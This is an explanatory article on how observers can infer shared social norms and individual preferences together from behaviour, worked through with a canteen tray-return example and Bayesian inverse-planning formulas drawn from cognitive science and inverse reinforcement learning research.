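# Inferring shared norms and individual preferences together from observed behaviour

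## Why an observer needs both norms and preferences

Joint inference of norms and preferences is the problem of working out, from what people do, both the rules their group shares and what each person likes. Travellers often face this problem when they watch whether diners leave a tip or how strangers greet each other, and must decide which of these habits apply to them too. Cognitive scientists model how people do this, and artificial intelligence researchers build programs meant to do the same.

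Tan and Ong (2019), in *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, introduce the problem with the example of a visitor sitting in a cafeteria in a foreign country. The room has a tray-return station at the far end and no sign about who should use it. A stranger finishes eating, walks the length of the room and returns a tray. The stranger may like returning trays, or people here may have to. Then a second person leaves their tray on the table, which makes a rule look less likely. A third person then loudly tells the second person off.

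After the rebuke, a rule looks likely again. The participants in Tan and Ong's experiment reasoned in much this way. The rebuke also changes the best explanation of the first stranger's walk, even though the visitor has learned nothing new about that stranger. This makes sense only if the visitor thinks everyone in the room shares some of the causes of behaviour.

### Working back from an action to its cause

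An observer can see a person cross a room, but not the desire or rule that led them to do it. The models in this field infer that cause by inverse planning, which Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) formalised in *Action understanding as inverse planning*. The observer assumes that the person chose the action more or less rationally, considers which hidden causes would have made it a sensible choice, and weighs these candidates with Bayes' rule. Baker and colleagues compare this to vision. Computer graphics turns a scene into an image, and vision recovers the scene from the image. Similarly, planning turns a goal into actions, and an observer recovers the goal from the actions. Philosophers, including Daniel Dennett, had long argued that people explain each other's behaviour by assuming rationality. Baker and colleagues turned this idea into a model that can be computed and compared with people's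 judgments.

The calculation starts with how much each option is worth to the person. Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues (2016), in *The Naïve Utility Calculus*, propose that people, from infancy on, expect others to pursue whatever gives them the most reward for the least cost. They offer this as an account of how people think others decide, which may differ from how anyone really decides. In its simplest form, the utility of an action *a* is its reward minus its cost:

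U(a) = R(a) − C(a)

The cost of returning the tray is the effort of the walk. The reward is whatever this particular person gains from returning it, apart from any rule about it. This individual reward is the person's taste, desire or preference in everyday terms.

People do not always take the best option, so the next step turns utilities into probabilities. Under softmax choice, a person picks an action with probability proportional to the exponential of its utility:

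P(a | R) = exp(β·U(a)) / Σ exp(β·U(a′))

The sum runs over all the actions *a′* open to the person. The number β measures how reliably the person picks the best option. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they pick the best option nearly every time. When two options have almost the same utility, the person could easily choose either.

This formula predicts an action from a reward. The observer has the opposite problem, with a known action and an unknown reward, so the observer computes the formula once for each reward the person might have. The result is the likelihood of each candidate: how probable the action would be if that candidate were true. The observer also needs a prior, meaning how probable each candidate was before the person did anything. Bayes' rule multiplies the two to give the posterior, the probability of each candidate after the action:

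P(R | a) ∝ P(a | R) × P(R)

Inferring a motive from an action depends heavily on the observer's prior. A walk across a canteen fits many motives, including a love of walking and a wish to look into the kitchen, and the action alone does not rule them out. Baker and colleagues make the general point that this inverse problem has no unique solution without strong prior assumptions about what people are likely to want.

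To predict what the same person will do next, the observer averages over the rewards that are still in play, giving each one its posterior weight:

P(a′ | a) = Σ P(a′ | R) × P(R | a)

where the sum now runs over the candidate rewards.

Baker and colleagues tested the approach by showing sixteen participants very simple films of a dot moving through a maze towards one of three marked goals. At various points, the participants rated how likely each goal was. In some films a solid wall stood in the way, and in others the wall had a gap. When the dot went around a wall with a gap, participants thought it less likely to be heading for the goal straight through the gap. When the wall was solid, the same path did not make that goal seem less likely. Participants were reasoning about what the dot would have done if it had wanted something else, which is how inverse planning works.

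The best model correlated at 0.97 with the average ratings across 99 films, but a crude rule based only on the dot's latest move reached 0.96. The stronger evidence for the model comes from films where the latest move was ambiguous but the earlier path was not. Participants used the whole path in those films, and the crude rule failed to predict their ratings.

One of the losing models assumed that each dot had a single fixed goal, so it could not represent a change of mind. When a dot set off for one goal and ended up at another, the model could only treat the detour as noise. It fitted the ratings best with β at 0.5, compared with 2 for the winning model, and reached a correlation of 0.82. The model left out a real cause of behaviour, so it explained the dots' movements using only the remaining causes, and its explanations were worse.

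### The tray without a rule

A reward-only model is an inverse-planning model without norms, so it has to explain every action by individual rewards and effort. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues describe how people reason within these limits. By default, observers assume that actions take effort and outcomes are rewarding. When no outcome seems to justify the effort, they can suppose that the person finds the action itself rewarding. For example, a tray on a rack is of no obvious use to the stranger who put it there, so an observer with a reward-only model concludes that the stranger likes returning trays.

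The length of the walk also affects what the observer infers. If the station were next to the table, returning the tray would reveal little, since even a tiny reward would be enough to motivate it. If the walk is long, only a large reward would be enough. This reasoning works well when people are acting on their tastes, but when they are following a rule, the observer wrongly concludes that the more burdensome the rule is, the more people enjoy doing what it requires.

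A numerical example shows how large this error can be. Suppose the walk lowers utility by 2 units, leaving the tray is worth 0, and β is 1. The observer's prior is that one person in ten is a tray-lover, who gains 4 units from returning a tray, and that everyone else gains nothing. Under softmax choice, tray-lovers return a tray with probability 88%, and everyone else does so with probability 12%. After seeing the stranger return a tray on Monday, the observer raises the probability that the stranger is a tray-lover from 10% to 45%. After seeing it again on Tuesday, the observer raises it to 86%.

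On Wednesday the stranger eats somewhere else, where the room is just as long but staff clear the tables and nobody expects diners to help. The reward-only observer predicts a 77% chance that the stranger will carry the tray back anyway. If the stranger never cared about trays and was only following the first canteen's rule, the true chance is 12%. More data from the first canteen makes the error larger, since a third return there would raise the prediction to 86%.

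In the first canteen the mistake does no harm, because the stranger does keep returning trays. It can lead to wrong predictions when the setting changes, and predicting behaviour in new settings is a large part of what inverse planning is for. *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2005), an earlier version of the theory, already used inferred goals to predict what an agent would do in new situations. *Planning with Theory of Mind* (Ho, Saxe and Cushman, 2022) argues that a model of hidden causes is most useful in such situations. Someone who has watched a colleague buy lunch every day can predict tomorrow's lunch from habit alone, but to predict what the colleague will do if he finds a gorilla in the car park, they need some idea of what he thinks and wants. An observer whose model of those causes is wrong loses this advantage in new situations.

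The other two people in the canteen raise a different problem. On the reward-only reading, the second person doesn't like returning trays, and the third either enjoys scolding people or cares a lot about where trays end up. Each explanation applies only to that person, so the visitor can't infer from it what to do with their own tray. Tan and Ong propose that people treat norms as constraints shared by everyone in a setting and desires as particular to each person, which lets them combine evidence about a norm from different strangers.

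A defender of the reward-only model has two replies. The first is that tastes overlap too. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues note that most people like sweets and dislike wasting time, so an observer could decide that people in this country tend to like returning trays. One person's behaviour would then be evidence about another's. But people keep their tastes when they go somewhere else, so the prediction for the second canteen would still be wrong. A shared liking for an activity also does not explain why anyone would scold a person who skips it.

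Jara-Ettinger and colleagues count damage to one's reputation as a cost, so a reward-only model could formally treat breaking a norm as another cost to subtract. But the observer would then have to know which actions carry that cost, and in which places. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues say it is unclear how anyone could put a cost on breaking a norm without knowing what the norm is, and they leave aside cases involving cultural norms as possibly more complex. An observer who works out the norm in order to fill in the cost is no longer using a reward-only model.

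Explaining everything by rules would be just as wrong. A canteen rule against leaving trays on tables would not explain why the second person broke it when the first did not. Ho and colleagues similarly point out that knowing the speed limit is not enough to predict which drivers will exceed it, or when. To predict that, an observer also needs to know what the drivers want. The joint model therefore treats each action as influenced by both a shared norm and individual rewards, which the observer infers together.

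### What makes something a norm

Norms are the social rules for what is appropriate, allowed, required or forbidden for members of a community in different situations (Setman and Kelly, 2020). They can be unwritten. A norm that requires something, such as returning trays, is an obligation, and one that forbids something, such as dropping litter, is a prohibition.

A norm differs from a pattern in what people do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) distinguishes shared rules of fairness from habits such as brushing one's teeth in the morning, which nearly everyone does and would do whether or not others did. A norm can also exist with hardly any visible pattern behind it. The encyclopedia cites a study of the Ik people during a famine, in which hunters went out alone so that nobody would be there to claim a share of the catch. An observer counting acts of sharing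 would have found very few, yet the hunters went to this trouble because a norm of sharing still applied to them. Tan and Ong leave mere regularities out of their models, reasoning that people can learn those directly by watching.

In an influential account of the difference, the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri argues that people follow a social norm because they expect others to follow it and believe that others think everyone should. In *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations* (2014), she adds that people with these expectations tend to conform even when they are personally indifferent or opposed to the behaviour.

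This explains what went wrong on Wednesday. The stranger's reason for returning trays depended on what the other diners in the first canteen did and expected, so it no longer applied in the second. A stranger who simply liked returning trays would still have had a reason to do so there. The models are cruder than Bicchieri's account. Tan and Ong's, for example, treats a norm as either present or absent and leaves out people's expectations. But it still includes a cause of behaviour that belongs to the place, which a reward-only model lacks.

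The rebuke is a sanction, a visible response to a violation. Scholars disagree about how closely norms and sanctions go together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points to norms that carry no sanctions, and to people who keep conforming when nobody could catch them. Bicchieri thinks that norms may not exist without sanctions, though she counts guilt and shame as sanctions. The dispute makes little difference to someone watching a canteen, because guilt is hard to see. A rebuke is good evidence that a rule exists, but a lunch without rebukes is weaker evidence that there isn't one.

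The visitor in the story inferred a rule for the whole room from watching three people for a few minutes, which seems like very little evidence. How few observations can be enough, and what must the observer assume beforehand? On its own, a returned tray fits a rule and a preference about equally well, so what further evidence tells the two apart, and are there cases where no amount of watching would? When observers get it wrong, do they mostly mistake obedience for preference, as the reward-only model does, or do they also see rules where people are only doing what they like?

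## How the joint model works

The joint model makes one change to the reward-only model's utility formula. It subtracts a penalty from the utility of any action that breaks a norm, and the norm is the same for everyone in the room.

### One norm and many rewards

In the canteen, the norm N has two possible values: N = 1 if diners must return their trays, and N = 0 if there is no such rule. Each person i also has an individual reward R_i(a) for each action a. To keep the formula short, R_i(a) here already has the effort of the action taken off. The utility of the action to that person is

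U_i(a) = R_i(a) − c·v(a)

where v(a) is 1 if the action violates the norm and 0 otherwise, and c is the cost of a violation. If there is no norm, nothing can violate it, so v(a) is always 0 and the formula becomes the reward-only model again. The cost might consist of guilt, the risk of a rebuke or a worse reputation. The model does not distinguish between these.

Softmax choice turns utilities into probabilities as before:

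P(a | N, R_i) = exp(β·U_i(a)) / Σ exp(β·U_i(a′))

When the only options are returning the tray and leaving it, the log-odds that person i returns it are β × (R_i(return) − R_i(leave) + c). The norm raises everyone's log-odds by the same amount, βc. Someone who dislikes the walk enough will probably still leave the tray, so the model can explain why the second person in the canteen broke a rule that the first one followed.

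Many actions, such as standing up to carry a tray across a room, are only the first step of a longer plan. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) therefore scores each step by the estimated cost of the best plan that begins with it, then applies softmax choice to those scores.

The observer sees the actions of n people and wants to know the norm and all the rewards. Bayes' rule gives the joint posterior:

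P(N, R_1, …, R_n | a_1, …, a_n) ∝ P(N) × Π P(R_i) × P(a_i | N, R_i)

The symbol Π means that the terms after it are multiplied together over all n people. This assumes that people's tastes are unrelated to each other and to the norm, and that diners do not copy one another. The formula also assumes that everyone in the room knows the rule. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024) build artificial agents that learn norms by watching others. They have each agent assume that the others know the norms, while acknowledging that this can be false. Without this assumption, each agent would have to work out what every other agent believes about the norms, as well as the norms themselves.

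To find the probability of the norm alone, the observer adds up the joint posterior over every combination of rewards. The sum separates into one factor for each person:

P(N | a_1, …, a_n) ∝ P(N) × Π [ Σ P(R_i) × P(a_i | N, R_i) ]

The part in square brackets is the probability of person i's action when the observer does not know what person i likes. Each person contributes one such factor, so everyone's behaviour is evidence about the norm.

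For one person's reward, the result is different:

P(R_i | a_1, …, a_n) = Σ P(R_i | a_i, N) × P(N | a_1, …, a_n)

where the sum runs over the possible values of N. Other people's actions appear only in the last term. They can change the observer's view of what person i likes, but only by first changing the observer's view of the norm.

### Three trays returned and one left behind

Suppose the visitor initially thinks there is a 20% chance of a tray-return rule and that 10% of people like returning trays. If there is a rule, a diner who likes returning trays does so with probability 0.95, and any other diner does so with probability 0.80. If there is no rule, the probabilities are 0.90 and 0.10. All six numbers are invented for this example.

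The visitor cannot see what a new diner likes, so the visitor averages over the two possibilities. The probability that a diner returns the tray is

with the norm: 0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.815

without the norm: 0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.18

A return is therefore about 4.5 times as likely if the rule exists. After the first diner returns a tray, the probability of the norm is

0.2 × 0.815 / (0.2 × 0.815 + 0.8 × 0.18) = 0.163 / 0.307 ≈ 0.53

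Then a second and a third diner each return a tray, and a fourth leaves one on the table. Each return by a new diner multiplies the odds that the norm exists by about 4.5. A diner leaves a tray with probability 0.185 if the norm exists and 0.82 if it doesn't, so an abandoned tray divides the odds by about 4.4 and roughly cancels out one return.

| What the visitor has seen | Probability of the norm | Probability that the first diner likes returning trays |
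|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| One return | 0.53 | 0.30 |
| Two returns | 0.84 | 0.18 |
| Three returns | 0.96 | 0.13 |
| Three returns, then one tray left | 0.84 | 0.18 |

The visitor's opinion of the first diner changes in every row, although the visitor sees nothing more of that person after the first return. If there is no norm, a return is good evidence of liking and raises its probability from 0.10 to 0.09 / 0.18 = 0.50. If there is a norm, nearly everyone returns trays, so the probability rises only to 0.095 / 0.815 ≈ 0.117. The visitor doesn't know which case applies, so they average the two figures, weighted by the probability of each case. The average is 0.53 × 0.117 + 0.47 × 0.50 ≈ 0.30 after one return and 0.96 × 0.117 + 0.04 × 0.50 ≈ 0.13 after three.

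This is called explaining away, in which one cause becomes less probable because another already accounts for what happened. In the example from *A Constraint Propagation Approach to Probabilistic Reasoning* (2013), a physician who finds evidence of one disease becomes less inclined to suspect others, even though a patient can have two diseases at once. The causes can be independent beforehand, as the rule and the first diner's tastes are here.

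Explaining away depends on how the two possible causes combine. *Qualitative Propagation and Scenario-based Explanation of Probabilistic Reasoning* (2013) shows when it occurs, and that the reverse happens when two causes have to act together. Someone who sees smoke and then finds flammable material should become more confident that there was also something to ignite it. In the canteen, explaining away occurs because liking matters less when there is a rule. Without a rule, a diner who likes returning trays is nine times as likely to return one as a diner who doesn't, but with a rule, only about 1.2 times as likely.

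The joint model also predicts better than the reward-only model in this example. Before seeing anyone, the visitor gives a new diner a 31% chance of returning the tray. After seeing three diners return theirs, the visitor raises this to 79%. A reward-only observer who also assumes that 10% of diners are tray-lovers stays at 18% for each new diner, however many others have returned their trays, because this observer learns about each diner separately.

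Suppose the first diner goes to another canteen, where the visitor knows there is no rule. After three returns in the original canteen, the joint model predicts a 21% chance that this diner will return a tray in the new one. The reward-only observer has raised the probability that the diner is a tray-lover to 0.50, and so predicts 50%. If the diner was only following the rule, the true chance is 10%.

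These results depend on the trays coming from different people. If the first diner instead returns a tray on all three days, the probability of the norm reaches 0.65 on the second day and stays there on the third. The probability that this diner likes returning trays rises to 0.45, whereas it fell to 0.13 when three different diners returned trays. One person's liking for returning trays explains all three of their returns quite well. Without a norm, three returns by different people would mean that all three like returning trays or that some of them made an unlikely choice.

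How fast the visitor learns depends on the starting assumptions. A visitor who initially gave a rule only a 2% chance would be 65% sure of it after seeing three trays returned, instead of 96%. A visitor with the original prior who thought that 40% of people like returning trays would be 68% sure, because many people would then return trays even without a rule.

The four return probabilities do not quite fit the utility formula either. A cost c large enough to raise a reluctant diner's probability from 0.10 to 0.80 would raise a tray-lover's from 0.90 to 0.997, but the example uses 0.95. Using 0.997 instead would leave every norm probability in the table the same to two decimal places. Tan and Ong also use a table of probabilities rather than utilities, but they obtained theirs by asking participants how likely each action would be.

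### Pooling evidence across people

The canteen example shows that pooling works when the model is true by construction. In *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018) tested pooling on real choices from the Moral Machine, a website that asks people whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. The researchers fitted their models to each respondent's answers to the first eight of a session's thirteen dilemmas and predicted the other five, using groups of 4 to 128 respondents.

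The joint model assumed that people's values vary around a group average, and it inferred the average and the individual values together. Its predictions kept improving as the group grew, while those of a model that treated respondents as unrelated got no better. The joint model also did better than a model that gave everyone the same values.

This is good evidence for pooling but weaker evidence about norms, because the group average that the researchers call a norm only summarises what the members value. The data do not measure the expectations that Bicchieri considers essential to a social norm.

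Pooling also requires the observer to know who belongs to the group. In the Moral Machine test, the researchers assumed that all the respondents in a sample belonged to one group. The model in that test builds on *Learning a commonsense moral theory* (Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2017), which simulated a learner in a society of twenty agents divided into two groups. The learner knew who belonged to which group and mostly saw its own relatives and group members. It quickly learned how they weighed other people's interests but remained very unsure about the other group. In the canteen, a visitor who didn't notice that the people carrying trays were all staff would pool the wrong evidence and might infer a rule for guests that does not exist.

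Watching people with different goals makes it easier to identify the norms they share. In *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) study how a robot could learn what is forbidden in a kitchen by watching experts. They assume the robot already knows what each expert is trying to do. The robot looks for actions that would have helped the expert but that the expert avoided. If it watches only one task, it tends to forbid everything the expert didn't do and becomes too cautious to be useful. Someone clearing a table and someone making a sandwich do different things, but neither breaks plates. The robot can drop many of the false restrictions by looking for one set that fits both tasks.

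### Constraints, costs and desires

The canteen model represents the norm as a penalty. Other models represent norms as hard constraints or as influences on what people want, and this choice can change what an observer concludes from the same behaviour.

A hard constraint removes the forbidden action from a person's options. In the formula, this means making c infinite. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) uses constraints of this kind. Its method starts with a model of what an agent would do if nothing were forbidden. It then selects the constraint that rules out the most expected behaviour without ruling out anything the agent actually did. If most unconstrained agents would cut across a square on a grid but the observed ones all walk around it, that square is probably off limits.

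A single exception refutes a hard constraint. Scobee and Sastry state that their method can learn a constraint only if every demonstration respects it, and they leave rules that people only generally follow to future work. In the canteen, if the norm were a hard constraint, its probability would rise to 0.98 after three returned trays and then fall to zero after one abandoned tray. Hard constraints also don't distinguish what people may not do from what they cannot do. One of Scobee and Sastry's examples is a car with a legal speed limit of 100 km/h and an engine too weak to accelerate beyond a certain rate, and their method represents both limits in the same way.

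A penalty lets people break the rule when they want to badly enough. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's agents subtract a penalty for each norm they would violate, multiplied by how strongly they believe in the norm, so an agent that is only half sure of a rule counts half its penalty. The penalty can also differ between agents, whereas the canteen model gives everyone the same c. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan check for violations in the agent's whole history because obligations with a deadline require it. If a cleaner has 20 steps to clean a polluted river, an observer cannot tell from any single step whether the cleaner has broken the rule.

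Costs can also represent other features of a social setting. For instance, *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026) treats a relationship between two people as changing how costly their actions are.

A high enough penalty can replace a constraint that forbids something outright, but not always one that sets a limit. For example, a canteen might let each diner leave a tray behind once a week. One diner gains a little from skipping the walk to return it, another gains a lot, and both always pick their best option. Under this rule, each will skip the walk exactly once a week. If the canteen instead imposes a fixed penalty for every skipped walk, a diner who gains more than the penalty will skip it every day, and one who gains less will never skip it, so no single penalty can make both of them skip it exactly once.

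In *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023) prove that when agents with different rewards share a limit on total cost, there may be no single penalty that explains all of their behaviour. They instead learn directly which behaviour is safe, without inferring the agents' rewards. Their method allows everything the agents did and any mixture of those behaviours, and forbids everything else. In their driving example, a learner watches cars turn left and right, then drives safely straight ahead. They show that no larger set of behaviours is guaranteed to be safe, but keeping to this set makes the learner very cautious when it has seen only a few examples. Kim, Swamy and colleagues note that the impossibility result does not apply to their own method, because it gives the shared constraint a different weight in each task.

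The remaining option is to let the norm change what people want. The observer replaces the prior P(R_i) with P(R_i | N), so that people in a place with the norm are more likely to want to do what it requires. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues do this by drawing each person's values from a bell curve around the group's average:

W_i ~ Normal(W_norm, Σ)

W_i lists the weights that person i gives to different moral principles, such as caring for relatives. W_norm is the average for the group, and Σ describes how much the members differ. The learner starts without knowing the average or the individual weights, and infers both together.

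Tan and Ong connect the view that norms influence people's actions only by changing their desires with David Hume, who held that desires are the only motives for action. They connect the view that norms influence actions alongside desires, as costs do, with Immanuel Kant's distinction between desire and duty. A third version of their model includes both effects, for norms that people have partly made their own but would feel bound by even if they hadn't.

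If the norm works by changing what people want, seeing others comply can make it more likely that the first diner likes returning trays, which is the opposite of explaining away. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the rule makes 80% of diners like returning trays, compared with 10% where there is no rule, and has no other effect. Diners who like returning trays do so with probability 0.90, and the others with probability 0.10. After one return, the probability that the first diner likes returning trays is 0.74, and after two more people return theirs, it rises to 0.95. When the norm was modelled as a cost, this probability fell from 0.30 to 0.13.

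The two versions also give different predictions for the first diner in the canteen without a rule. If the rule is a penalty, it no longer applies there, and the diner has a 21% chance of returning the tray. If the rule has changed what the diner likes, and the diner keeps that taste, the chance is 86%. An observer who has only watched three people return trays in one canteen would find it hard to tell which prediction to trust, since those returns are likely under both versions.

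### Computing the posterior

The simplest way to compute the posterior is enumeration. The observer lists every combination of norm and rewards, multiplies the prior of each by its likelihood, and divides each product by the total so that the probabilities add up to one. With four diners, each of whom either likes returning trays or doesn't, and one possible rule, there are 32 combinations. The observer can save work by dealing with each diner separately for each value of N, as in the calculation above. The work then grows in proportion to the number of diners, whereas the full list doubles with each added diner.

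This shortcut does not help when there are many possible norms, since several can hold at once and each may affect the same action. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's agents consider 68 candidate norms, and any subset could be in force, so there are 2⁶⁸, or about 300 billion billion, possible sets. A computer that checked a billion sets every second would need more than 9,000 years to check them all.

Sampling avoids having to list every possible explanation. In one common method, the computer starts with a guess about the norms and everyone's rewards and repeatedly proposes a small change, such as adding a rule or deciding that one diner likes returning trays after all. It accepts any change that makes the guess more probable, and accepts a change that makes it less probable with a probability equal to the ratio of the new guess's probability to the old one's. Calculating this ratio requires only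 the prior and likelihood of the two guesses, so the computer never has to add up all the alternatives. Over a long run, it spends more time on the more probable explanations, so the share of time in which a rule is present estimates that rule's probability. A run that is too short can miss good explanations that are very different from the starting guess.

Other methods save time by computing only part of the answer. Scobee and Sastry's method adds one constraint at a time, choosing whichever makes the observed behaviour most likely. It produces a single set of constraints without estimating how probable the alternatives are.

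Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan use a mean-field approximation, which keeps a separate probability for each candidate norm and treats these probabilities as independent. After each observation, the agent takes one norm v and asks how likely the action would be if v were the only norm in force:

P_new(v) ∝ P(a | only v is in force) × P_old(v)

The agent repeats this for each of the 68 norms, making 68 small updates instead of considering all 300 billion billion possible sets of norms. Because it judges each norm as if there were no others, behaviour that one norm already explains can still count as evidence for another, and the agent can come to believe in several overlapping norms when one would have been enough.

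## When a rule and a taste predict the same behaviour

After seeing three diners return their trays, the visitor in the last example was 96% sure that there was a rule. Much of that confidence came from assuming that only 10% of people like returning trays. If the visitor also considers that nearly everyone here might like it, even weeks of watching the canteen may not show whether diners are following a rule or doing what they like.

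To see why, split each person's reward into two parts:

R_i(a) = m(a) + e_i(a)

Here m(a) is what members of the group gain from action a on average, and e_i(a) is how far person i differs from that average. Putting this into the joint model's utility formula gives

U_i(a) = [m(a) − c·v(a)] + e_i(a)

The norm and the average taste appear only together, inside the brackets, so we can infer their total from behaviour in one setting but not how much of it comes from each.

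Suppose the average diner in one canteen loses 2 units by returning a tray and 4 units by leaving it, because leaving it breaks a rule. Returning the tray is then better by 2 units. In another canteen there is no rule, and the average diner gains 2 units by returning a tray, so returning it is again better by 2. If individual diners differ from the average in the same way in both canteens, every pattern of returned and abandoned trays is equally probable in both. The observer's odds between the two explanations therefore stay at their prior value, however many diners the observer watches.

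When a norm and a taste predict the same behaviour, no amount of the available data can distinguish them, a problem called a failure of identifiability. It arises only for tastes that the whole group shares. One diner's unusual liking for returning trays predicts different behaviour from a norm, because a norm would also make the other diners more likely to return theirs.

Inverse reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that infers rewards from behaviour, has a more general form of the same difficulty. Scobee and Sastry note that infinitely many rewards can fit the same behaviour. In the extreme case, if an agent gains nothing from any action, whatever it does is optimal.

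### A canteen full of tray-lovers

The earlier numbers show how little the canteen itself can reveal. When there was a rule and 10% of people liked returning trays, 81.5% of diners returned theirs. Now suppose instead that there is no rule but 90% of people like returning trays. Without a rule, these people return their trays with probability 0.90 and the others with probability 0.10, so the share who return them is

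0.90 × 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.82

A hundred returns in a row would multiply the odds in favour of the popular taste by (0.82 / 0.815)¹⁰⁰, or about 1.8. But under either explanation, about 18 of a hundred diners would leave their trays, and each abandoned tray slightly favours the rule. With 82 returns and 18 trays left, the odds move by less than 1%. If the popular taste is the true explanation, the visitor would need to watch roughly 28,000 diners to expect odds of ten to one. If 89.4% of people liked returning trays instead of 90%, the two explanations would predict exactly the same return rate, and no number of diners would be enough to tell them apart.

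A visitor who thinks a popular taste is plausible should therefore be less sure that there is a rule. Suppose the prior is 20% for the rule, 20% for the popular taste and 60% for neither. After three returns, the probability of the rule is 49%, about the same as for the popular taste.

In this example, following the same diners over many days would help distinguish the rule from the taste. If returning trays were a popular taste, one diner in ten would hardly ever do it, whereas under a rule even reluctant diners would do it four times in five. But this works only because the spread of tastes differs between the two explanations. In the general formula, the individual differences e_i are the same under both, so observing repeated visits would not help tell them apart.

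The visitor does much better by watching new people from the same population in a second canteen that is known to have no rule, where a shared taste would still show.

| What the visitor sees | Probability if there is a rule and 10% like returning trays | Probability if there is no rule and 90% like returning trays | Shift in the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tray returned in the first canteen | 0.815 | 0.82 | 1.01 to 1 for the taste |
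| Tray left in the first canteen | 0.185 | 0.18 | 1.03 to 1 for the rule |
| Tray returned where no rule applies | 0.18 | 0.82 | 4.6 to 1 for the taste |
| Tray left where no rule applies | 0.82 | 0.18 | 4.6 to 1 for the rule |

A single tray left in the second canteen is stronger evidence on whether people follow a rule or a taste than a hundred trays returned in the first. Three trays left there favour the rule over the taste by about 95 to 1.

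An observer who cannot leave the first canteen has to rely on the prior, and some practices are easier to judge this way than others. In *NormGym*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a simulated world in which a newcomer has to work out a community's hidden rule. Their 50 rules are deliberately arbitrary, such as zigzag queues and fixed rhythms of moving and waiting. An observer would find it much harder to believe that everyone in a room happens to enjoy zigzag queues than that most people like a tidy table.

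### Changing the place, the role, the group or the audience

The second canteen is useful only if the visitor is right about its rules. If the staff there get annoyed when diners carry trays into the kitchen, diners leave them on the tables because of a different rule. People also choose where to eat, and those who hate carrying trays may prefer a canteen with table service. Their behaviour would then be little evidence of the tastes of people in the first canteen.

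Following the same people from one canteen to the other avoids that selection problem, but the move may change what they want. *Caring Cooperators and Powerful Punishers* (2017) reports an experiment that aroused either a caring motive or a desire for power in participants. The two motives had different effects on how participants cooperated and how they punished people who broke norms. This result counts against the assumption that preferences stay fixed across contexts, which an observer needs when comparing two places.

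A change of role can help distinguish a norm from a taste because many norms apply only to people in certain roles. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, give the example of conduct that is fitting for a judge but not for a litigant. A waiter who carries trays all day at work but leaves his own on the table when he eats out probably isn't especially fond of carrying them. But a role often changes a person's rewards as well as the rules, and the waiter may carry trays at work because he is paid to.

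Comparing groups doesn't show whether a behaviour comes from a rule or a taste, because both the norm and the average taste can differ between groups. If locals in the canteen return their trays and foreigners leave them, the locals may be following a rule that the foreigners don't know, or they may share a taste that the foreigners lack. Watching the locals abroad would be more useful.

The observer can also look at what people do when nobody seems to be watching. *A computational account of multiple motives guiding context-dependent prosocial behavior* (Lugrin, Hu and Ruff, 2025) distinguishes extrinsic motives, such as fear of sanctions and concern for reputation, from intrinsic motives, which remain when those concerns are absent. If a diner stops returning trays as soon as the room empties, a liking for returning trays can't have been the main reason. The diner may have feared breaking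 a rule or just wanted to look considerate. If the diner carries on alone, the reason could be a taste or a wish to avoid the guilt of breaking a rule.

### Known interests and larger incentives

An action that goes against what a person is known to want is good evidence of a norm. If the visitor knows that a diner dislikes returning trays, and she returns one here, the odds of a rule rise by a factor of 0.80 / 0.10 = 8. If the diner is known to like returning them, the odds rise by a factor of only 0.95 / 0.90, or about 1.06. Because the visitor knows what this diner likes, it no longer matters how common the taste is among other people.

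An observer who equates people's wants with their material interests will see rules wherever people are generous. *The motive cocktail in altruistic behaviors* (2024) reports experiments in which people could pay to punish a wrongdoer or help a victim. There were 157 participants in a laboratory and another 1,258 online, the experiments covered 100 situations, and the model that fitted best had seven motives. Someone who paid to help a stranger in those experiments lost money, but may still have wanted to do it.

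If the canteen pays diners to leave their trays, their response can show how strong their combined motive for returning them is, but usually not how much of it comes from a norm and how much from a taste. In the formula, a payment of b for leaving a tray lowers the advantage of returning it by b, whether that advantage came from a norm or a taste. In the example where returning was better by 2 units, a payment of 4 makes it worse by 2. With β at 1, the average diner's chance of returning a tray falls from 88% to 12% under both explanations.

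Incentives help distinguish a norm from a taste when the norm is a hard constraint. Under such a norm, no payment would persuade anyone to leave a tray, whereas someone acting on an ordinary taste would leave one if paid enough. But a person with a very strong taste would also refuse every realistic offer, so this test works best when many people with different tastes all refuse.

### Rebukes and explanations

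A rebuke can distinguish a rule from a taste even when the setting stays the same. Suppose, using invented numbers, that people rebuke someone who abandons a tray 30% of the time when there is a rule and 2% of the time when there isn't. One rebuke then multiplies the odds of a rule by 15, while an abandoned tray that nobody comments on divides them by only 1.4.

NormGym relies on this kind of evidence. When a newcomer breaks a rule there, the forbidden move still works, but a public sanction follows immediately. The newcomer therefore can't learn what is permitted just by testing which moves are possible. Li and colleagues note that compliant behaviour can narrow down the candidate rules, while a sanction is direct evidence that the community treats a particular action as forbidden.

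Outside a simulation, sanctions are less dependable evidence of a rule. The person who scolds may only be acting on a private taste. Silence can also mislead, because people may avoid the trouble of intervening. The model in *The motive cocktail in altruistic behaviors* includes a tendency to act as if an inequality between two other people barely exists when correcting it would be expensive. Diners who care about the rule may likewise ignore a tray to avoid an argument.

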